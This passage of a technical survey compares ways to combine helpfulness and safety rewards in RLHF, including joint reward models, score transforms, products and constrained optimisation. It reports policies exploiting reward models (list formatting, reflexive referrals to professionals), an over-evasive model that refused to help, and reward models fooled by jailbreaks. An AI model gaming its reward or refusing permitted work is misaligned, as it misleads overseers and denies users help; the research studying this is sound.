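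Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the underlying statistical problem as confounding. In their example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer answers with more jargon, so the data doesn't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the person judging. Similarly, helpfulness annotators rarely judged dangerous prompts, so a helpfulness model's score on such a prompt is largely extrapolation, as is any sum that includes it.

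They also argue that a prompt rarely shifts every response's score by the same amount. The ideal summary is shorter than the ideal story, for example, so the value of brevity depends on the task. The value of a refusal also depends on the prompt, and a joint model has to learn this interaction.

Bai and colleagues varied the helpfulness share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, always with 42,000 comparisons. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture. In a separate test, they multiplied the harmlessness part of the loss by up to ten. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. Adding a summarisation dataset to the mixture did not reduce accuracy on any task, which suggests that the difficulty comes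 from conflict between objectives rather than from having several of them.

Switching works less well when users disguise the purpose of a prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models on this dataset and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response. For each prompt, they checked whether each model scored the harmful response higher than a safe one.

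| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The joint model kept most of the helpfulness model's accuracy but failed on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The researchers did not test adding the two specialists' scores, so the result doesn't show whether that would have done better. They also tested a joint model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wide when the objectives conflict. Judging responses by the bottom 1% of this range cut the failure rate to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%.

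### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova ran the most direct comparison between joint and specialist models. They trained their 54 reward models on Anthropic's data with three random seeds, starting from three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, a family of small open models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They tested the models on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks from three benchmarks.

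Their main measure, behavioural retention, is the share of the specialists' correct decisions that the joint model also gets right:

Retention = |C_joint ∩ (C_help ∪ C_harm)| / |C_help ∪ C_harm|

Here C_joint, C_help and C_harm are the sets of test items that each model gets right. An item counts in the denominator if either specialist gets it right. Average retention was 0.567 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on the harmlessness tasks. The highest and lowest results in each group were:

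| Test | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Joint model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval Hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% | 0.958 |
| Misleading answers (LLMBar Neighbor) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% | 0.238 |
| Refusing offensive requests | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% | 0.872 |
| Refusing other harmful requests (Do Not Answer) | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% | 0.326 |

The Do Not Answer result is the most worrying for safety, since the joint model lacked most of the specialist's gain from harmlessness training. The LLMBar result is harder to interpret. The harmlessness model did much better than the helpfulness model on LLMBar, which penalises answers that look helpful but don't follow the instruction. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive answers. But a model that simply favoured whichever response looked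 less helpful might also do well on LLMBar and badly on AlpacaEval, as the harmlessness model did.

Retention adds little information beyond ordinary accuracy here, because the specialists tend to make opposite mistakes, so at least one of them is right on most items. The joint models averaged 50.5% accuracy on the helpfulness tasks and 61.0% on the harmlessness tasks, close to the retention figures.

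Low retention also doesn't show that the scores fail to add. If the helpfulness model favours the wrong response by three points and the harmlessness model favours the right one by one point, their sum favours the wrong response. A joint model that matched the sum exactly would therefore lose retention on this item. Perfect retention wouldn't show that the scores add either, because it counts only correct decisions.

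The joint model's scores also bunched more tightly around zero than the specialists' scores did, even when it ranked the responses correctly. Bai and colleagues similarly found that their joint models were slightly under-confident, while their helpfulness models were well calibrated. Averaging probabilities would produce this pattern, as in the table of leads above. Adding two opposed scores could also produce it, because they partly cancel. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing all three models' scores on the same pairs of responses.

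The findings may not carry over to the much larger reward models that developers use. On held-out data from Anthropic's dataset, the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 joint model scored 64.4%, about six points below the specialists' scores on their own data. The 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 73.2%, about one point below. Its average retention on the harmlessness tasks was 0.73, compared with 0.53 for the smaller model. Size did not help consistently in the GPT-2 family, where the largest joint model was about six points behind its specialists. All 54 models learned from one dataset, so the results also reflect how Anthropic collected it.

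### Conflict in the shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the source of the interference inside the networks. For each specialist, they picked the neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. The shared neurons mentioned earlier made up about half of the combined set, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random in the same proportions from each layer.

They tested what these neurons do by setting their activations to zero in the joint model:

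| Neurons switched off | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

If half of the combined set is shared, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which doesn't fully explain the difference. However, the researchers selected highly active neurons, so the shared group may contain neurons that are important for any task. Switching them off shows that the joint model depends on them, but it can't show that they carry conflicting information.

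To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the joint model, a technique called patching, and recorded how the joint model's accuracy changed on each task. They scored a task +1 if both specialists' activations moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on the harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. The shared neurons therefore seem to serve the two objectives in incompatible ways on harmlessness tasks. The average on the helpfulness tasks was −0.04, too close to zero to suggest much conflict.

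### When shared training helps

Sharing a network doesn't always cause interference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a reward model called SMORM with two linear heads on the same features φ. One head learns from comparisons and the other predicts numerical ratings for several attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of their losses:

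−log σ(w · (φ_chosen − φ_rejected)) + ‖Wφ − ratings‖²

Here w and W are the weights of the preference head and the attribute head, respectively. Both losses adjust the features, whereas ArmoRM keeps its features frozen. Zhang and colleagues argue that the ratings train the network to make finer distinctions in quality, while the more plentiful comparisons train it to place good responses above bad ones.

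Two theorems support joint training. In the first, the average attribute score is at least c times the preference score, minus a constant. In the second, with enough data, the preference and attribute heads both have lower expected error than if each were trained alone. Both theorems assume that responses people prefer also tend to have higher attribute ratings overall. If the objectives conflict, c can become negative, and a higher preference score then lowers the guaranteed minimum for the average attribute score.

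In the SMORM experiments, joint training with a 2-billion-parameter model raised the preference head's average on RewardBench from 64.2 to 71.0 and its safety score from 66.2 to 81.1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the attribute head improved from 66.0 to 79.9. Some individual scores fell, such as the score on difficult chat questions, which dropped from 65.1 to 61.0 in one set-up. SMORM also had a data advantage because it learned from both datasets, while each baseline learned from only one.

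The researchers also trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and averaged their outputs. When they used this average to choose the best of several responses, it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weaker. Adding separately trained scores can therefore be worse than training one model on both objectives.

These results don't contradict Tanwar and Atanasova's. SMORM's attributes are mostly aspects of a good answer, whereas on a dangerous prompt the response labelled more harmless is often the one that would be labelled less helpful. SMORM also has a separate output head for each kind of data, so no single score has to fit both. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on opposed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, so their results don't show whether separate heads would prevent interference in the shared features.

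### Measuring conflict by angle

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for examining reward models, including a tool intended to detect such conflicts before a policy is trained. The tool represents each objective as a direction in the network's features and calculates the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It labels a pair "aligned" above 0.5, "orthogonal" between −0.2 and 0.2, and "in conflict" below −0.3.

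Nadaf compared the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in two reward models. Cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model with a single output, and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. The tool used for the comparison found no conflict in either model, although ArmoRM's lowest value falls in an unlabeled range between the tool's categories.

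These cut-offs are conventions, and none of Nadaf's experiments tests whether a policy becomes less safe when the cosine drops below −0.3 or remains safe above 0.5. The angle also doesn't reflect how the features vary together. In the audit of ArmoRM described earlier, heads with nearly perpendicular weights produced strongly correlated scores. The angle doesn't measure additivity either, since two linear heads on the same features add exactly even if their weights point in opposite directions.

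Another of Nadaf's experiments shows that a component can contribute a large share of a reward model's score without having a large causal effect on it, even though the score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the model's layers. Nadaf measured each component's effect by replacing its activations on a preferred response with those from a rejected one. In one helpfulness example from Skywork-Reward, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but replacing its activations had almost no effect. Replacing those of a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. Across three examples for each model, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM, though six examples are too few for a precise estimate.

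## Weighted sums compared with saturating scores, products and constraints

A weighted sum of helpfulness and safety scores can favour the wrong response even if both scores are accurate and share a scale, because one score compensates for the other at a constant rate. With weights w₁ on helpfulness and w₂ on safety, an extra point of helpfulness makes up for a loss of w₁/w₂ points of safety, whether the response was harmless or already dangerous. Researchers have instead tried giving less credit for raising a score that is already high, multiplying the scores, and maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm.

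### Responses that no fixed weights can select

For the earlier dual-use question, no positive weights rank the safe partial answer above both the full answer and the refusal.

A graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis shows why. Each reply is a point, and all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. The best reply is the last point this line touches as it slides outwards. The partial answer lies just inside the line that joins the full answer to the refusal. At a helpfulness of 0.3, that line passes through a safety of 0.82, while the partial answer has only 0.80.

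Points on the line joining the full answer and the refusal are the average scores of policies that choose randomly between them. A policy that gives the full answer 22% of the time and otherwise refuses has mean scores of 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.82 for safety. It has a higher weighted total than the partial answer for any positive weights, even though more than one user in five gets the dangerous reply.

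Multiplying the two scores changes the result:

| Policy | Mean helpfulness | Mean safety | Mean product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 22% full answers, 78% refusals | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Points with the same product lie on a curve that bends towards the origin, so maximizing the product can select a point that a weighted sum, with its straight lines of equal score, would miss. The mixture scores poorly because the scores are multiplied for each response before averaging, and neither of its two responses has a high product.

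A product still lets a gain in one score offset a loss in the other, but the rate varies with the scores. An extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.10 to the product if safety is 1, 0.02 if safety is 0.2, and nothing if safety is 0. If the full answer's safety score were 0.25 instead of 0.20, its product would be 0.25 and it would rank first again. The ranking also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons alone do not determine. Adding 0.5 to every safety score leaves the ranking by any weighted sum unchanged, but it changes the products to 0.70, 0.39 and 0.15, so the full answer ranks first by a wide margin.

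Multiplying one score by a positive constant doesn't change a ranking by products. To make safety count for more, a developer has to raise the safety score to a power. The exponent acts as a weight because the logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores. With safety squared, the three replies score 0.04, 0.19 and 0.10.

### The chance that a response is good on both counts

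Wang and colleagues derived a saturating score from an explicit goal. They treat each response as either good or not good on a given quality, and they want the policy to answer as the reference policy would if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's reference probability by its chance of being good, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. An exponent of 1/β controls how strongly the policy favours good responses:

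π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/β)

The policy that maximises a reward u under a KL penalty has a similar form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(u(x, y) / β)

The two expressions match if u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. To get that probability from a reward model, Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. If the reference response scores r_ref, the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of σ(r − r_ref), so the reward to maximise is

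u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

This is the log-sigmoid transform. It is close to a straight line for scores well below the reference and almost flat for scores well above it:

| Lead over the reference response | Chance of being good | Transformed score |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −4.02 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.02 |

Moving from −4 to −2 adds 1.89 to the transformed score, while moving from 2 to 4 adds only 0.11. Training therefore rewards improving a bad response more than improving a good one. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. The smaller factor seems more sensible, since a learned reward model probably can't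 reliably distinguish two such good responses.

For two qualities, the goal becomes a response that is good on both. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of being good on both is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂_ref)

The total is additive in the transformed scores but not in the raw ones. An example from Wang and colleagues shows the difference:

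| Response | Chance of beating the reference on quality A | Chance of beating it on quality B | Sum of raw leads | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them leaves the relative probability of the two responses unchanged. With the transform and β = 1, training multiplies the probability of the balanced response relative to the other by 0.81/0.45, or about 1.8.

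The result in this example holds even if the two judgements are not independent. A response that is good on each count 90% of the time must be good on both at least 80% of the time, and the lopsided response can't be good on both more than 45% of the time. Independence matters more in the middle of the range. If a response has a 50% chance of being helpful and a 50% chance of being safe, its chance of being both could be anything from 0 to 50%, while the formula gives 25%. The true figure could be much lower than that on a dangerous prompt if the same details make an answer both helpful and unsafe.

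The transform also limits how much a gain in one quality can make up for a loss in the other, whereas a plain sum sets no limit. A response that matches the reference on both qualities has an estimated 25% chance of being good on both. However high its helpfulness score rises, the helpfulness factor can increase only from 0.5 to 1. That increase would offset at most a fall in the safety factor from 0.5 to 0.25, which corresponds to a drop of 1.1 points in the safety score.

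The cap gives little protection if the reference is too high, because transformed scores far below the reference behave almost like raw ones. A response that trails the reference by four points on both qualities totals −8.04, and one that trails by six on safety and two on helpfulness totals −8.13, so the transform barely distinguishes them.

### Tests of the log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues tested the transform in 2024 on models that were small for the time. They trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models with 220 million parameters on Anthropic's data, then used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference when training for harmlessness alone. A stock reply is a poor standard for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and trained an estimator of the 85th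 percentile of the responses' scores.

In experiments that trained on one quality at a time, the transformed reward gave better results than the raw reward at every distance from the starting model. This held whether the results were evaluated with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences or with a prompted PaLM 2 model. The transform also reduced the use of shortcuts. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to format their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a professional such as a therapist or lawyer.

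The researchers compared the transformed sum with raw weighted sums at helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best raw sum. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum produced more wins, both after PPO and when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 sampled responses. Its responses also had closer helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

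The result could come from less compensation, less reward hacking or both. For policies that stayed close to the starting model, Wang and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to reduced compensation, because those policies had little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward models. The gap widened for policies that had moved further away, where reward hacking made the raw sum much worse.

Neither part of the transform worked alone in a test on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from a constant shift. Applying the log-sigmoid with the reference fixed at zero did worse than using raw scores, because zero has no consistent meaning across prompts.

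The experiments don't establish how well the method handles dangerous requests, because the combined training used prompts only from the helpfulness dataset. The method also still requires choosing a trade-off. The researchers added the transformed scores without weights, but the reference levels act much like weights. Lowering the helpfulness reference makes helpfulness saturate sooner, which shifts the emphasis to harmlessness.

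### The Inada transformation

Economists have long used curved utility functions for goods that people value less as they get more of them. The Inada conditions, for example, require that an extra loaf of bread be worth a great deal to someone with none and almost nothing to someone with plenty. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, applied this idea to reward scores. For a threshold τ and a penalty factor k, the version that worked best for them is

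T(r) = k(r − τ) if r ≤ τ
T(r) = log(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

They chose k = 2 and τ = 0, and transformed only the harmlessness score. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for each. Both raw sums are 1. After the transformation, the first total falls to −1 and the second to 0.91.

The function is less strict than the economic theory behind it, which requires an infinitely steep slope at the bottom. The function's slope below the threshold is always 2, so two extra points of helpfulness offset one point of harm. The helpfulness score is untransformed, so the amount of harm it can offset has no cap.

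Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, with the transformation and compared it with a version trained on the plain sum. The judge was a larger Gemma model, according to a workshop version of the paper (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026). Excluding ties, it preferred the transformed version in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the transformed version won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost about 11%.

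The paper's tables give a reason to doubt that the transformation caused this. They include runs in which the researchers transformed the helpfulness score instead, at many settings. At one setting, the formula reduces to r + 3, which adds three points to every response's reward. Adding a constant cannot change which policy is optimal, so this run's objective was equivalent to the baseline's. On the test set, the run beat the baseline in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, the same figures as the main result. Another run, which added five points, won 47% of harmlessness comparisons and 57% of helpfulness comparisons. Because runs with equivalent objectives differed this much, a single comparison is weak evidence of the transformation's effect.

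The shape of the function also doesn't easily explain the ablation results. When the researchers removed the extra penalty for harm but kept the flattening of high harmlessness scores, the model became so evasive that it won only 7% of non-tied helpfulness comparisons. Making high harmlessness scores less valuable should, if anything, have made the model more helpful.

### OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety

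For safety-related prompts, the reward that Yuan and colleagues used in training GPT-5, released in August 2025, was

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 if the response complies fully with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for instance by explaining a refusal and offering a safer alternative.

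A product needs each score's zero to have a defined meaning, and here it does. A severe violation gets no reward, however useful its content, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. In the three-reply example, a refusal that pointed the user to good legitimate resources might score 0.5 for helpfulness instead of 0.1. Its product would then be 0.50, above the partial answer's 0.24. The definition of helpfulness can therefore matter as much as the choice between adding and multiplying.

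OpenAI tested the approach, which it calls safe-completion training, by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. One was trained with the new method, and the other learned to comply or refuse depending on the request. The researchers sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four responses to each prompt with each model, and had a reasoning model grade them.

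Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the grading scheme, which gives bare refusals the lowest score and responses with safety information or alternatives a higher one.

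The researchers also asked people to compare the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each set of comparisons. The reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They were also more likely to say that the safe-completion model better balanced helpfulness and safety.

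These results support the training method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model also learned from examples of partial answers and constructive refusals. Its reward then graded violations by severity and gave credit for indirect help. The refusal-trained model was not trained on a weighted sum of the same two scores. To test multiplication alone, OpenAI would have to keep the examples, prompts and both reward models the same and change only h · s to w₁h + w₂s.

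The comparison between OpenAI's released models, GPT-5 and its predecessor o3, is more realistic, but its results are even harder to attribute to a single cause because the models also differed in architecture, training data and general ability. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed moderate or high potential harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### A limit on average harm

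Another approach is to maximise helpfulness while keeping harm below a set level. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues replace the safety reward with a cost C, which is higher for more harmful responses. Annotators compare pairs of responses for harmlessness and also label each response safe or unsafe. They train the cost model on both kinds of data, with an extra loss term that pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, so that zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

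The goal they start from is to maximise expected helpfulness with C ≤ 0 for every response. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible responses, they relax the condition to one on the average:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

Here R is the helpfulness score and d is a safety margin. To solve the problem, they introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price for harm, and train the policy to maximise

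E[R] − λ(E[C] + d)

With λ fixed, λd is a constant, so the objective reduces to the expected value of R − λC, a weighted sum with weights of 1 and −λ. Unlike in ordinary scalarisation, λ changes during training, rising while average cost is above the limit and falling while it is below. The developer therefore chooses a limit on harm instead of a weight. Dai and colleagues report that this balanced the two objectives better than fixed weights did.

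A limit on the average can still lead to the mixtures described earlier. Suppose a developer requires a mean safety score of at least 0.8 in the three-reply example. Always giving the partial answer meets this limit, with a helpfulness of 0.3. So does giving the full answer 25% of the time and refusing 75% of the time:

Mean safety = 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.80
Mean helpfulness = 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

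If we ignore the KL penalty, the mixture solves the developer's problem better, although a quarter of its replies are dangerous. At the corresponding multiplier, λ = 1.125, the full answer and the refusal both total 1.225, while the partial answer comes last with 1.2. Adjusting λ automatically finds the right weight for the limit, but no value of λ puts the partial answer first.

### Limits on individual responses

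The same problem arises across prompts. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a model gives an extremely cautious response to one prompt, with a cost of −10, and a harmful response to another, with a cost of 5, the average cost is −2.5. The model therefore meets a limit of zero on average cost despite the harmful response.

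Their remedy, RePO, replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a response gets no credit for being safer than required. The costs in their example become 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 now breaks the limit. Applied to the three replies with a safety requirement of 0.8 and λ = 2, the change gives the following totals:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Cost (0.8 − safety) | Total with C | Total with max(C, 0) |
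|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With the ordinary cost, the refusal wins because it earns credit for its surplus safety. Without that credit, the partial answer wins for any λ above about 1.17, so a developer who uses this penalty does not need to find a precise weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) similarly proposes a fixed penalty in place of the changing multiplier.

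RePO trains on helpfulness alone for the safe responses in each batch, and on helpfulness minus λ times cost for the unsafe ones. In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a constraint on average cost did not make the model safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

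Peng and colleagues prove that their formulation is equivalent to requiring C ≤ 0 for every response, but only if λ can grow without limit. At any finite λ, a sufficiently helpful response can still outweigh its penalty. A language model also normally gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so it can approach zero violations but can't guarantee it. A hard threshold also makes the choice of response sensitive to small errors in the cost model. If the developer's requirement were 0.81 instead of 0.80, the partial answer would fail it too, and with a large λ the refusal would score higher.

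A constraint can also cover the whole distribution of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires that, for any cost threshold, the trained policy be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed it. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance, and its strictness depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy always gives the partial answer, the mixture with 25% full answers fails because it produces severe harm more often. If the reference policy gives the full answer 40% of the time and otherwise refuses, the mixture passes. In the paper's experiments, the method produced more harmless responses than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness.

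### Confidence that the average is low enough

Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model meets its cost limit on new prompts, so HC-RLHF adds a statistical test. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) divide the prompts into two sets and train the policy on the first. During training they make the constraint pessimistic by adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then measure costs on the second set and calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model.

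HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose true mean cost is above the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses. In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, it never returned a model above the limit. When GPT-4 compared a 3-billion-parameter model's responses to 100 test prompts, it preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and by 46% to 29% on harmlessness.

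High confidence in the mean does not imply that most responses are safe. Suppose a model's costs on 4,000 test prompts average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5. The upper bound at δ = 0.1 is

−0.2 + 1.28 × 5 / √4,000 ≈ −0.1

The model meets a cost limit of zero, but if its costs follow a bell curve, about 48% of its responses still have a cost above zero.

The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users learn to rephrase them. The guarantee applies to the learned cost rather than to harm itself. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone, whereas Dai and colleagues also use safe and unsafe labels. Those labels tied a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so without them it is unclear what a mean cost below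 zero shows about safety.

### Finding the multiplier

Adjusting λ and the policy together can make training unstable. If λ is too low, the policy becomes harmful and λ rises. By the time the policy responds, λ may be too high, so the policy becomes too cautious and λ falls again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) points out that the usual theory guarantees only that the policy averaged over the whole training run approaches the best solution. Developers release the final model, which may be far from that average.

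They illustrate this with a problem with only two responses. The first has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The mean safety score must be at least zero, so the policy can give the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it 30% of the time, and this 30/70 mixture is the best solution.

The correct multiplier λ is 1, which makes the weighted totals of the two responses equal, at 0.3. Small errors in λ have large effects because the KL penalty in the example is weak (β = 0.05). If λ were fixed at 0.9, the best policy would give the unsafe response 76% of the time, compared with about 5% at 1.1. In a simulation, the ordinary method of updating λ and the policy kept oscillating.

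The researchers' optimistic primal–dual method replaces the current gradient for λ, g, with 2g − g′, where g′ is the previous gradient. This extrapolates the recent trend and damps the swings. They prove that the method converges to the best solution when it can adjust each response's probability directly, and to somewhere near it when the policy is a neural network. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, it achieved higher reward and better safety than ordinary updates. However, they chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable, so the experiment shows that the new method tolerates poor settings more than it shows an advantage over a well-tuned ordinary method. Greater stability also doesn't change the solution itself, which in the toy problem still gives the unsafe response 30% of the time.

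Choosing λ does not require retraining the model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sample several responses from an unchanged model and select the one with the highest r − λc, where r is helpfulness and c is cost. They prove that, for the best KL-penalised policy at each λ, average cost never increases as λ rises. A simple search on a small set of prompts can therefore find the smallest λ that meets the cost limit. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this value was 0.6.

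The selected score is a weighted sum, so it has the same limitation as any other weighted sum. Among the three replies in the example, a weight on harm just below 1.125 selects the full answer and one just above it selects the refusal, but neither selects the third reply.

The calibrated λ gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods that don't retrain the model, as measured by separate helpfulness and cost models. Omitting the penalty produced very harmful responses, and raising λ to 2.0 reduced helpfulness for little gain in safety. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, had the best balance overall.

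Changing λ made hardly any difference when GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the helpfulness and cost models. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities into a general impression, and they recommend relying on the separate models. But part of the measured gain may exist only in the learned scores, because the selection and evaluation models come from closely related research on the same kind of data. Human ratings of each quality would help settle this.

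## From a summed reward to an optimal policy

Suppose a developer trains a policy on r₁ + r₂, the sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score. Any given policy's average reward is exactly the sum of its average helpfulness and safety scores. But the best achievable reward can be lower than the sum of the best achievable scores, because one response may be best for helpfulness and another for safety. With a KL penalty, the optimal policies for the two scores combine by multiplication.

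### Average reward and best reward

For any fixed policy π,

E_π[r₁ + r₂] = E_π[r₁] + E_π[r₂]

This holds no matter how strongly the two scores conflict. In the earlier dual-use example, a policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half has a mean helpfulness of 0.55, a mean safety of 0.60 and a mean total of 1.15.

The best achievable total reward, by contrast, is at most the sum of the separate maxima, and it equals that sum only if some reply is best on both scores. Here, the full answer has the highest helpfulness score, 1.0, and the refusal has the highest safety score, also 1.0. These maxima add up to 2.0, but no reply has a total above 1.2. A developer who trains one policy for each score and adds up their results will therefore tend to overestimate what a single policy can achieve.

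### The optimal policies multiply

The KL-penalised objective can be rearranged into a form that shows its solution:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Here π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*. So π* is the optimal policy, and the highest penalised value is V(r) = β log Z.

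If r is a sum, exp(r/β) is a product. Writing π₁ and π₂ for the optimal policies for each score alone,

π* ∝ π_ref · exp((r₁ + r₂)/β) ∝ π₁ · π₂ / π_ref

Dividing by π_ref avoids counting the reference policy twice. If the weights on the scores add up to 1, the reference cancels and π* is proportional to π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂.

With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each of the three replies a probability of one third, the result is:

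| Reply | Helpfulness policy | Safety policy | Policy for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.525 | 0.198 | 0.356 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.261 | 0.361 | 0.322 |
| Refusal | 0.214 | 0.441 | 0.322 |

Multiplying the first two columns and rescaling gives the third exactly. All the probabilities in the third column are close to one third because the penalty is strong compared with the differences in total score. With β = 0.1 the policies are more decisive, and the product looks very different from an average:

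| Reply | Helpfulness policy | Safety policy | Policy for the sum | Average of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 99.90% | 0.03% | 57.6% | 50.0% |
| Safe partial answer | 0.09% | 11.9% | 21.2% | 6.0% |
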